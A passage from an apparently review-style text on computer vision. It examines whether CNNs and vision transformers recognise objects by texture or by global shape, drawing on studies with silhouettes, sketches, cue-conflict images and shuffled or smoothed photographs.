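The stylised photographs are more useful for telling the two explanations apart. Their texture was no guide to the label and they included no line drawings, yet training on them raised accuracy on drawings from 14% to 50%. This is what one would expect if the original network had depended too heavily on texture. The evidence is imperfect, because training on photographs in thousands of painting styles may also have made drawings less unfamiliar to the network.

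Wang and colleagues found something similar with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers usually train a network on three of these styles and test it on the fourth. AlexNet scored 87.7% on photographs and 54% on sketches when tested this way. Wang and colleagues then added a small second classifier that predicts the label from single patches of the picture, and trained the main network to make those predictions fail. This discourages the network from relying on local patterns such as texture. The version that did best on sketches raised accuracy on them to 64.1%, again without training on any, while accuracy on photographs rose by only about two points.

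Retraining helped much less with the rough sketches of Singer and colleagues. The network's correct answers rose from one to nine out of 42, which was not a statistically significant improvement, while people got 90% right. Singer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that rough sketches may still have been unfamiliar after retraining, because ImageNet-Sketch consists mostly of detailed drawings. The second is that recognizing a very simple sketch may require a sensitivity to global shape that the network lacks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require retraining the network on rough sketches of other objects.

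Baker and colleagues suspected that special training could not teach CNNs to classify by global shape, but they left the question open. The success with detailed drawings doesn't prove them wrong, because such drawings also contain many local shapes.

Cutler and colleagues retrained a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and can relate each patch to every other, on pictures of shaded objects with misleading textures. Its accuracy in naming the shape of shaded objects rose from 62% to over 97%. It also scored over 97% on flat, unshaded versions, which it had not trained on. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, it scored about 83% on the flat versions. However, the training and test pictures came from the same 100 computer models of objects such as mugs and elephants. The network may have learned what those particular objects look like, so we can't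 tell from these scores how well it would do on the silhouette of a new object.

*TuringViT* (2026) reports ImageNet-Sketch scores of 69.8% to 75.5% for five recent models trained to match pictures with text. The models were not trained specifically on the test's 1,000 labels. Researchers write a sentence for each label, and the sentence that best matches the picture counts as the model's answer. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses sentences that begin "This is a sketch of a", so the text already identifies the picture as a sketch. In *IronViT* (2026), which combined ImageNet-Sketch with four other tests, the best averages came from PE-Core and SigLIP2, two models trained directly on pictures and text. Large collections of captioned pictures presumably contain many drawings. If so, a score of 75% shows that a model can name drawings, but not how well it would classify a kind of picture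 absent from its training.

### A network that learned to detect closed contours

A network that does well after training on line pictures may still not have learned what the researchers intended. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, demonstrate this with a closed-contour task. Each picture contained a line of three to nine straight segments that either formed a closed loop or stayed open, with shorter lines around it as distractions. People shown two pictures picked the one with the closed line 88% of the time. A ResNet-50, trained first on ImageNet and then on these pictures, classified new ones as open or closed with 99.95% accuracy.

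To test whether the network had learned what a closed contour is, Funke and colleagues tried 15 variations of the images without further training. The network still did well with curved lines and with contours that had more pieces than before, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different width or colour. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

The researchers also trained BagNet-33, a version of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields never exceed 33 by 33 pixels. It can't follow a contour around the picture, yet it reached nearly 90% accuracy. The distracting lines consisted of pieces at least 32 pixels long, so a loose end on a shorter piece showed that the main line was open. ResNet-50 doesn't seem to have depended much on this unplanned clue, because it still did well on a variation of the task that made the clue misleading and caused BagNet-33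 to fail. It remains unclear how ResNet-50 solved the task.

Retraining a network on one kind of line picture may therefore make it familiar with only that kind. VGG-19 lost much of its accuracy on white silhouettes, and the network that Singer and colleagues retrained might likewise have lost much of its new accuracy if its test pictures had been drawn in white on black.

Funke and colleagues point out that failure on white lines doesn't prove the network had no concept of a closed contour, since two systems with similar abilities can still perform differently. Similarly, a network may fail on silhouettes because the kind of picture is unfamiliar, even if it can recognize shape.

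### Whether people and networks took the same test

The closed-contour study illustrates three of the five checks that Funke and colleagues recommend: testing whether a result holds for other pictures, not assuming that a method that works is the only one that could, and not assuming that a machine solves a task as a person would. Comparisons on silhouettes and outlines have had trouble with the other two, which are isolating the one difference of interest between people and machines and matching the conditions under which they are tested.

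People and networks often have different numbers of possible answers. In the tests by Baker and colleagues, people could give an everyday name, while the networks had to choose among 1,000 labels. Geirhos and colleagues reduced this problem by using 16 categories, but only the people knew the categories in advance, and the networks had still learned to make much finer distinctions. Cutler and colleagues note that people, too, rely more on texture when they must tell similar things apart, such as two kinds of terrier.

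People's scores can look very poor under other conditions. For *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object, drawn within 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. Other people then chose from 1,854 labels to name a sample of the sketches, and were right for 3% of the 4-second ones and 20% of the 32-second ones. The scores were low partly because the list of labels was so long, and partly because most of the sketches came from ordinary people using a mouse or trackpad. Many wrong answers were also close in meaning to the right one. In the study by Singer and colleagues, which used an artist's sketches and accepted synonyms, people were right 90% of the time.

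Mukherjee and colleagues also tested 17 networks, but trained a new final classifier for each one on sketches of the same 128 kinds of object. The networks could therefore choose only those 128 labels, while people could also choose from 1,726 others. So instead of comparing accuracies directly, the researchers looked at whether the same sketches were hard for both people and networks. There was some agreement, but much less than between two groups of people.

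People also have far more practice than the networks. Geirhos and colleagues gave their participants 320 practice trials with photographs, showed them the right answer after each mistake, and offered a bonus of up to €5 for accuracy. The networks got no preparation for the altered pictures. A lifetime of looking at drawings probably matters more. Children draw a face as a circle with two dots and a house as a square with a triangle, and people can recognize such drawings from a very early age, as *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* points out. The comparison with the partly retrained VGG-16 is fairer in this respect, but people were still ahead by 17 points on drawings and 69 on sketches.

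The choice of pictures can also favour either people or models. Funke and colleagues re-examined a study that had cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 71 points and computer models' by only 14, which the original researchers took as a sign that people use features the models lack. Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure but used BagNet-33 to choose the crops. The network's confidence in the correct label fell by 99 points at the last step. It was as sensitive as people to small losses of information, but in different parts of the picture.

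Baker and colleagues used only outlines that people named without error, so their set could not include any that people find hard and networks find easy. Geirhos and colleagues instead selected original images that the networks classified correctly. This probably made the networks' drops in accuracy look somewhat larger, because accuracy started at 100%, whereas VGG-16 scored 79% on the photographs used by Singer and colleagues. The selection may also have favoured typical views, which would make the silhouettes easier. Neither effect seems big enough to account for drops of around 50 points.

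Most of these sets are also small. In a set of 42 objects, each object accounts for more than two percentage points of the score, so a different choice of animals and tools could change the result considerably. ImageNet-Sketch avoids this problem by covering all 1,000 labels, but its drawings are not versions of particular photographs, so researchers can't use it to compare the same object with and without its texture.

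## Preferring texture and depending on texture

Researchers who say that a network is biased towards texture can mean that it prefers texture or that it depends on texture. A network prefers texture if it classifies an image by its texture when shape and texture point to different objects. It depends on texture if its accuracy falls when researchers weaken the texture and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

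People also prefer some cues without depending on them. If a film dubs a famous actor with someone else's voice, most viewers identify the actor by face, but they would still recognize the actor's own voice on the radio.

A network can have the strongest possible preference for texture without depending on it at all. For example, a hypothetical network might give each label one point if the shape fits and two if the texture fits, then pick the label with the most points. A photograph of a bear gives "bear" three points. A bear's shape with elephant skin gives "elephant" two points and "bear" one, so the network always follows the texture when the two conflict. If the bear's surface is blank, "bear" still gets one point and every other label gets none, so the network is still right.

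Suppose some wrong label always gets a point and a half by accident. The network still names ordinary photographs correctly and still answers "elephant" for the bear with elephant skin, but it gets every blank bear wrong. It prefers texture as much as before, but it has gone from not depending on texture at all to depending on it completely. We therefore can't use a test of preference to determine whether a network will recognize silhouettes.

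### Silhouettes filled with another object's texture

Baker and colleagues first tested whether VGG-19 preferred shape or texture. They filled each of 40 silhouettes, which they also tested in black, with the surface of a different object. The images included a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an otter covered in a speedometer. People readily named the shapes in pilot tests. VGG-19 could choose from all 1,000 labels, including one for the shape and one for the texture.

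| Measure | Shape label | Texture label |
|---|---|---|
| Network's first choice | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| In the top five | 8 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| More probable of the two | 17 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Mean rank | 209 | 158 |

Neither shape nor texture had a clear advantage. Shape was slightly ahead in the top few answers. Texture was ahead over the whole list, but a split at least as uneven as 17 to 23 would happen by chance about two times in five. For 31 of the 40 pictures, the first choice matched neither cue. For an aeroplane filled with otter fur, the top three labels were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", and neither "airliner" nor any other name for the plane ranked close to them.

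The kind of object made much more difference. VGG-19 gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only 3 of the 20 animals. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. On average, it gave the shape label a probability of 17.9% for artefacts and 1.75% for animals, and the texture label between 3% and 4% for both. VGG-19 therefore has no single preference across all pictures, but it tends to follow the shape when it can recognize it, as with a trombone or an abacus.

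The misleading textures may also have done less harm than they seem to. VGG-19 had the correct shape label in its top five for only 8 of these silhouettes, compared with 20 when they were black. But it did about as badly when they were plain red or white, so the drop from 20 to 8 is not good evidence that the textures biased the network towards other objects.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues wanted images that looked something like photographs but whose shape and texture indicated different objects. They made these images by style transfer, a technique based on the Gram matrices described earlier. A program adjusts an image's pixels until its feature maps in a deep layer resemble those of one photograph, such as a picture of a cat, and its Gram matrices resemble those of another, such as a picture of elephant skin. Matching the feature maps keeps the cat's parts in place,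 while matching the Gram matrices adds the skin's wrinkles without fixing where they appear.

ResNet-50's top three labels for the resulting cat were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri", a lemur (26.4%), and "black swan" (9.6%). The elephant skin alone produced the same top three in the same order. The top label for the original photograph was "tabby cat" (71.1%).

The full test combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures, three for each of the 16 categories. The researchers made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category, because the cues in those images did not conflict. Ten people classified the images using the same procedure as for the silhouettes. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

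The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The table gives it as a percentage, next to the accuracies on silhouettes and edge maps from the same study.

| | Shape bias | Silhouettes | Edge maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 75 | 87 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 44 | 40 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 49 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 54 | 18 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 48 | 24 |

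All four networks followed the texture more often than the shape, while people almost always followed the shape. But AlexNet, which had the highest shape bias of the four networks, did worst on silhouettes, and ResNet-50 did best with a shape bias of only 22.1%. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support using shape bias to measure how well a network recognizes silhouettes.

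The match with edge maps is closer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they compared categories in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Across a range of CNNs and vision transformers, the categories that models could identify by shape in cue-conflict images tended to be the ones they could identify from edges. There was no such match with silhouettes. Style transfer keeps many of an object's inner edges, so a network can give a "shape" answer by recognizing a keyboard's keys rather than its outline.

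Geirhos and colleagues ran a control experiment with textured cut-outs like those of Baker and colleagues, to check whether style transfer itself had caused the result. The 32 people tested still favoured shape. The networks' preference for texture was weaker than before. This is surprising at first, because a cut-out lacks the object's inner edges and so shows less of its shape than a style-transfer image does.

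The background is a likely reason, since style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture, whereas a cut-out has plain white around it. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested 86 models and found that masking the background of style-transfer images also raises shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues trust the cut-outs less because these images separate shape from texture less clearly. Even so, the strength of a network's preference seems to depend a good deal on how researchers combine the two cues.

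### What shape bias leaves out

Shape bias ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose three networks classify the same 1,200 cue-conflict images:

| Invented network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 264 | 936 | 0 | 22% |
| B | 66 | 234 | 900 | 22% |
| C | 200 | 50 | 950 | 80% |

A and B have the same shape bias, although A recognizes something in every picture and B recognizes nothing in three-quarters of them. C has by far the highest shape bias, but it recognizes fewer shapes than A and far fewer textures. Engineers who changed A into C could therefore report a large gain in shape bias, even though the network had become worse at recognizing both.

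Many answers match neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Kim and colleagues tested a set of ImageNet-trained CNNs and let them use all 1,000 labels. On average, the answer matched the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%, so three-quarters matched neither. When Kim and colleagues counted only the labels that belong to the test's own categories, the averages rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

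Those averages give a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the short list. Part of the difference may come from guessing. A network that chose at random from 16 categories would match the shape and the texture equally often, for a shape bias of 50%. Guessing therefore moves a network's score toward 50%, and a guess is more likely to match the shape or the texture when the list is short.

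People's score of 95.9% also needs careful interpretation, because the textures in these images are hard to make out. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures right, and agreed with each other much less about the textures.

Suppose that someone with no preference recognizes cues at these rates, and that recognizing one cue doesn't affect the chance of recognizing the other. They would recognize only the shape in 45% of the images, only the texture in 9% and both in 33%. If they tossed a coin whenever they recognized both, they would give a shape answer for about 62% of the images and a texture answer for about 26%, which is a shape bias of 71%. People's actual shape bias of 95.9% is far higher, so they do seem to prefer shape, but the right baseline for them is 71% rather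 than 50%.

The same difficulty affects another of Geirhos and colleagues' controls. Ten people who were told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers concluded that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. But the participants may also have clicked on the shape's category because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

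Kim and colleagues propose measuring each cue separately. They made white line drawings of objects from ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and scrambled patches of surface from ten with a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry. A network's score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all 1,000, so a correct label in second place scores 0.5 and one in hundredth place scores 0.01. ImageNet-trained CNNs ranked the correct label first for 46% of the drawings and 63% of the patches.

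On these pictures, texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ResNet-50 doesn't rely strongly on texture. However, pictures with only one cue can't show which cue the network would follow when the two conflict. The drawings and the patches also show different objects, so texture's share depends on which categories the researchers chose. It would presumably have been higher for objects with more ordinary shapes.

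### Three objections to cue-conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test says little about how networks recognize ordinary photographs. They have three objections to its design:

- The textures contain more than texture. One image combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs, and it includes the colours of the chairs and pieces of their contours.
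- The texture covers the background as well as the object. CNNs gather evidence from all over the picture, so the cue that takes up more of it has an advantage.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the typical shape of each category, which may have led them to look for shapes.

The point about the background has the most support, since networks follow texture less often when the background is blank. The chair parts are a problem only if texture is supposed to exclude local shape. Geirhos and colleagues did not expect it to, as their photographs crowded with bottles show. The icons could have raised people's shape bias, but they had no effect on the networks.

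The networks did give more texture answers than shape answers. Burgert and colleagues object mainly to what others have inferred from this. They argue that when cues conflict, one may determine the network's answer because it is conspicuous, even if the network could do without it. Some later work makes this distinction. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes classifiers that moved a long way towards shape on cue-conflict images, but presents this as a shift in preference, not as proof that they rely less on texture.

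### Smoothing and shuffling photographs

To measure dependence, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives little weight to those of a very different colour. In a photograph of a brown bear on snow, the hairs of the coat blend into an even brown, while the bear's outline stays fairly sharp.

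Burgert and colleagues weakened shape with the shuffled grids described earlier. They describe the 3-by-3 grid as suppressing global shape. Each of its squares is about 75 pixels wide and may contain the bear's whole head. They describe the 6-by-6 grid as suppressing local shape, since its squares are about 37 pixels wide and cut through the head as well.

Twenty people took the same test as the networks. They saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from 16 written names or a button marked "not clear". The table shows relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals.

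| | Smoothed | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.948 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy to smoothing, 17% to coarse shuffling and 72% to fine shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mostly on local shape. People also lost the most from fine shuffling, but only 24%. A ResNet-50 with newer training did much better, so architecture can't be the whole explanation.

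The 72% depends partly on a strict scoring rule. A network's answer counted as correct only if the labels in the right category had a combined probability of more than 0.5. When the researchers instead took the category with the highest probability, relative accuracy after fine shuffling rose from 0.276 to 0.361. Smoothing still reduced accuracy far less, leaving relative accuracy at 0.840.

The small loss from smoothing depends more on the choice of pictures and labels. Burgert and colleagues had mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with great confidence, and the network only had to get the broad category right. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet labels, average relative accuracy after smoothing was 0.62, so the network lost 38% of its accuracy instead of 20%. It probably needs the texture of the coat more to tell one breed of retriever from another than to recognize a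 dog. Fine shuffling still did more damage, lowering average relative accuracy to 0.24, and it was worse than smoothing for 88% of the labels.

### Whether the researchers weakened both cues equally

Comparing the effects of smoothing and shuffling does not show whether a classifier depends more on texture or shape, because smoothing removed less of the texture than fine shuffling removed of the shape. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the amount of fine variation in brightness, and shape by how well the edges in the altered picture matched those in the original. By these measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while fine shuffling left only about 18% of the shape.

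We could try to correct for this by dividing each loss of accuracy by the amount removed. Smoothing removed 48% of the texture and lowered accuracy by 20.5%, or 0.43 points for each point of texture. Fine shuffling removed 82% of the shape and lowered accuracy by 72.4%, or 0.88 points for each point of shape. By this measure, accuracy would still depend about twice as much on shape as on texture. But this assumes that accuracy falls linearly as a cue gets weaker, and the car shows why that may be wrong. Accuracy may fall only slightly when the first half of the texture is removed, then sharply when the rest is.

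The percentages for shape are also doubtful. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, by Jiang, Luo and colleagues, points out that moving a photograph five pixels to the side makes the shape measures fall sharply, because the edges no longer line up with the original. The object's shape hasn't changed, so a figure of 18% doesn't mean that 18% of the useful shape information is left.

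Jiang and colleagues looked for a scale that would suit both cues. They described each picture by a fixed set of simple features, such as how much the brightness varies at different scales in each part of the picture. Then they calculated how well these features separate the 16 categories:

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

The damage from an alteration is 1 − J(altered)/J(original). If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25, whether the alteration changed texture or shape. The researchers could then compare texture and shape changes that did equal damage.

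Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. They altered texture with an ordinary blur and shape with a distortion that bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. At equal levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the bending. They conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape, at least with these two alterations.

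This reverses Burgert and colleagues' result, but it also has weaknesses. A blur softens contours along with fur. On the two shape measures that Jiang and colleagues took from the earlier study, a typical blur lowered scores to 79% and 57% of their original values, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to lost shape. Bending is also gentler than shuffling because it keeps neighboring parts together. The scale measures how much harder a picture has become to classify using one simple set of features, which may not be the ones a CNN uses.

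These studies therefore don't settle which of the two cues CNNs depend on more, because the result changes with how researchers weaken the cues. Both studies do show that CNNs depend on fine surface detail to some extent. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about a fifth under the bilateral filter in one study and by more than a third under a typical blur in the other, while people's accuracy fell by only 2% under the bilateral filter.

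### What fine shuffling destroys

Shuffling also makes a photograph unfamiliar because it adds a grid of straight seams where unrelated pieces meet, and few training photographs contain anything like it. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying thin strips along the seams of a shuffled picture and laying them over the original, which added the same grid lines but left all the parts in the right place.

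| Standard ResNet-50, relative accuracy | Seams only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 grid | 0.950 | 0.921 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.809 | 0.548 |
| 8-by-8 grid | 0.540 | 0.069 |

In the 8-by-8 grid, the seams alone reduced accuracy by 46%, about half as much as shuffling did. Burgert and colleagues are right that the seams can't explain the whole loss, but the seams may explain a large part of it. The seams also interrupt some real contours, so their effect can't all be attributed to unfamiliarity. For ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, the same seams reduced accuracy by only 9%, while shuffling reduced it by 65%. This is better evidence that broken shapes cause much of the loss, at least in that network.

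Whether the features that shuffling breaks count as texture also depends on the definition. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the form of an object's parts as local shape. Geirhos and colleagues use a broader definition of texture that can include such parts. A network that recognizes a crowd of bottles by their necks is therefore using local shape by the first definition and texture by the second.

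The bilateral filter fits the narrower definition because it removes fine grain but leaves larger markings, such as a zebra's stripes, which most people would call texture. Squares 37 pixels wide may cut across those markings. When fine shuffling lowers accuracy, the cause may therefore be the loss of a shape, such as the curve of an ear, or of a surface pattern too large to fit inside one square.

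The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Geirhos and colleagues conclude only that CNNs rely on texture instead of global shape, and don't extend that conclusion to local shape. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled large squares of each picture, the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, which is compatible with that conclusion. It is not strong support, because people can use global shape and still kept 96.5% on the same pictures. A square that contains a whole head may be enough to identify the animal.

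### Why a network can cope with smoothing and fail on silhouettes

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the photographs were smoothed. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested fell from 100% accuracy on photographs to 54% on silhouettes. These results are consistent because smoothing leaves most of what a silhouette removes. A bear in a smoothed photograph still has a brown coat, a shaded belly, eyes, a muzzle and a meadow behind it. It also keeps about half of its texture, by Burgert and colleagues' measures.

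Cues can also substitute for each other, which makes each one look less important than it is. Suppose a network gives "bear" one point each for texture, colour, shading, inner edges and outline, while some wrong label always gets two and a half. Removing any one cue leaves "bear" with four points, so the network still gets the right answer, and a researcher who tested the cues one at a time would conclude that it depends on none of them. A silhouette removes every cue except the outline, which leaves "bear" with one point, so the network always chooses the wrong label.

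Real networks probably fall between this case and one in which a network relies on a single cue. Burgert and colleagues also weakened two cues together, in networks that they had trained further on several collections of photographs. With colour removed, the networks were more accurate on smoothed pictures than on shuffled ones. But a smooth greyscale photograph keeps its shading and inner edges, which a silhouette lacks. Shading alone improved the scores of the networks that Cutler and colleagues tested with misleading textures by 11 percentage points.

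The cue-conflict results are more useful for understanding the glass figurines, which are in effect real-world cue-conflict images. VGG-19 may have labeled them as glass kitchenware because of their texture, just as ResNet-50 classified the cat in elephant skin by its texture. Even a network that could recognize a bear without any texture might make this mistake with a glass bear.

Silhouettes don't usually contain a rival texture of this kind, although flat black can act as one, as in VGG-19's "academic gown" errors.

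## Local shape and global shape

VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for half of the 40 black silhouettes. All the figures had the same flat black surface, so only their contours could distinguish a trombone from a camel. VGG-19 therefore cannot recognize objects by texture alone. It must use shape in some way, though evidently not in the way that lets people name the other half as well.

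Baker and colleagues suggested that the network uses pieces of contour but ignores their arrangement, an idea they call the local contour feature hypothesis. A filter can detect the claw of a hammer from a few edges close together, and the claw may be enough to make "hammer" a likely label. In that case, the network would give the same answer even if the claw stuck out of the wrong end of the handle.

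This would explain some of the stranger errors. A porcupine's spines look like feathers at close range, which may be why VGG-19 labeled it a bald eagle. For the glass shark, the network ranked "warplane", "hammerhead" and "airliner" above "great white shark", perhaps because fins resemble wings. But a hammerhead has much the same overall form as a great white, so a network that used global shape could also give that answer. Once you have seen an error, you can almost always find a local resemblance to explain it, so Baker and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on new pictures.

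### Rearranged parts and jagged edges

Two tests used six silhouettes for which VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. One test moved the parts of each object to the wrong places, which destroyed its global shape but kept most of the pieces of contour. The other kept the global shape and added small, sawlike teeth all along the edge.

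Ten students saw the rearranged objects and ten others saw the jagged ones. Both groups also saw 24 ordinary silhouettes of other things, mixed in with the test pictures. The students wrote down what each picture showed, first after seeing it for one second and then again without a time limit.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19: correct label in top five | People, one second | People, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
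| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

(The 23% comes from the paper's text. Its results for the separate objects average 28%, which is also the figure in its abstract.)

The students from the first group named about 95% of the ordinary silhouettes. Only one of the ten students recognized the rearranged hammer after a second, and none did with unlimited time. VGG-19 missed only the shirt, though its top five answers included "sweatshirt". When the edges were jagged, the network's answers included poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers, and the correct label had a mean rank of 96.3.

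Six pictures is a small sample. Five of them came out differently in the two tests, all in the same direction, but a result that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16 if both alterations were equally harmful. The probabilities are more convincing than the counts, because on average VGG-19 gave the correct label 26 times as much probability for the rearranged objects as for the jagged ones.

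The arrangement may still have had some effect, because the correct label got 2.26 times as much probability when the parts were in the right places. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that moving the parts also damaged some local features, so either change could explain the lower probability.

The jagged edges are harder to interpret because they remove smooth curves and also look like fur. Three of the network's wrong answers were dogs with curly or wiry coats, so VGG-19 might have registered the camel's shape and still favoured "poodle" because of the edge. The mean rank of 96.3 doesn't rule this out. ImageNet has 120 dog labels, so a network that put every dog ahead of the camel would rank the camel 121st at best, however well it had detected the camel's shape.

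People and the network also had slightly different tasks. All the students pointed out that the rearranged objects were not real examples of the objects, and one described the violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar". Someone who recognizes the claw of a hammer in a jumble of parts may well not write "hammer". VGG-19 has no label for a jumble and must divide its probability among its 1,000 labels. Some of the gap between 5 out of 6 and 23% may therefore reflect what people thought they should write.

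### Circles made of corners

A real object has so many local features that it is hard to know which ones a network uses. Baker, Lu and colleagues, in *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), therefore switched to circles and squares. They replaced AlexNet's 1,000 labels with two and used 16,000 outlines of different sizes, four fifths to train the network and the rest to check its accuracy. In one version, only the last layer's weights could change, so the network had to use the features it had learned from ImageNet, while in the other, all the weights could change. The first version misclassified 1.7% of the outlines it had not trained on, and the second misclassified 1.0%.

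The researchers then drew eight shapes whose local and global shape differed. Four were squares with sides made of half-circles, and four were circles with edges made of right-angled corners. Both versions of AlexNet called all four squares circles. They also called the two large circles squares, so their answers matched the global shape only for the two small circles. VGG-19 gave the same eight answers. The corners on the small circles may have been too fine for the filters to detect, so that the edge registered as a smooth curve.

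AlexNet did not need to use global shape in this training, because a straight edge or a corner is enough to tell a plain square from a plain circle. The researchers therefore trained it again on circles and squares built from straight lines, squiggles, small clouds or stars, so that the small elements no longer distinguished circles from squares. AlexNet learned the new task almost perfectly, and its answers now matched the global shape for six of the eight test shapes instead of two. VGG-19 improved from two to four.

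The changed answers for four shapes seemed to count against the hypothesis, but AlexNet gave those same answers, with about the same confidence, when the researchers broke the shapes into disconnected fragments. It also called a circle made of fewer, larger corners a square. Baker and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to rely on coarser filters, which blur the small elements together and detect the longer curve or straight run that they form. But AlexNet still did not seem to use how those runs fit together.

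In another test, the researchers placed short lines at random angles around an invisible circle or square. AlexNet got 1,350 of 1,369 circles right but only 59 of 1,369 squares. (The paper gives its accuracy as 59.3%, but these counts work out at 51.5%, about the same as guessing.)

These numbers also suggest a weakness in the main test, since AlexNet may classify a shape as a circle unless it detects a clear straight edge or corner. It classified six of the eight test shapes as circles before the second round of training and six afterwards, though not the same six. A network that classified every shape as a circle would match the global shape for four of the eight, so a score of six is less impressive than it sounds, and a score of two depends partly on which shapes the network mistakes for circles.

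The researchers saw the same tendency in a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs. It called nearly everything a circle, including a rhombus. They found no sign of global shape in its answers, but calling a rhombus a circle doesn't fit the local hypothesis either, because a rhombus has straight sides and corners.

People can also recognize objects from separate pieces that have none of the right local features. Baker and colleagues drew a dog as a few tilted rectangles, and AlexNet gave 32 other labels more probability than any of its dog labels. The conference abstract *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* describes a broader test that used fragmented line pictures, with 12 possible answers. People's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how broken up the lines were, while most networks did only slightly better than chance at every level of fragmentation.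 Some of the networks also struggled with complete contours, so they may have had trouble with line pictures in general, not only with joining the pieces.

### Animals put back together the wrong way round

According to York University, Nicholas Baker and James Elder returned to silhouettes in 2022 with pictures they called Frankensteins. They cut an animal's silhouette in two across the middle, flipped one half left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear treated this way still has its head and paws, but the head is above the hind legs. The study's data, published in Baker's *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (2022), cover whole, fragmented and Frankenstein versions.

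People became less accurate when the halves no longer matched, but the CNNs did about as well as before. This is better evidence than the six rearranged silhouettes because a Frankenstein is still a single figure with most of its contour intact. It also avoids the problem with the jagged edges, which can look like something else, such as fur.

Doshi and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work for symmetrical shapes. A turtle seen from above looks much the same after half of it has been mirrored. They also think that black-and-white silhouettes may hide subtler differences in arrangement. The method also leaves each half intact, so it would not detect whether a network uses the position of the ears relative to the muzzle, or of one leg relative to the next. The Frankensteins therefore show only that CNNs make little use of how the upper half of an animal relates to the lower half.

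### Smoothing the edge of a silhouette

Moving parts around always breaks the contour somewhere. One can avoid this by describing the whole contour as a sum of waves and changing some of the waves. Imagine a point that travels once around the edge of a silhouette as t goes from 0 to 1, and write its position as a complex number, z(t) = x(t) + iy(t). Then

z(t) = Σₖ cₖ exp(2πikt)

The terms with small k describe broad properties, such as the body's length relative to its height, and those with large k describe small bumps, such as claws. Each cₖ has an amplitude, which sets how strong the undulations at that scale are, and a phase, which sets where they fall along the edge.

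*Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* (Baker, Wilder and Elder, 2024) used this description to alter silhouettes from nine categories of animal, then tested 68 people, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, on them. One method removed waves above a chosen frequency, leaving a smooth blob with roughly the right proportions. Another kept the amplitudes but randomized the phases, so the edge had its usual amount of roughness in the wrong places.

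People did slightly worse with the misplaced roughness than with the smooth blob, while the networks did considerably better, even though the roughness contained no correct information about where anything was.

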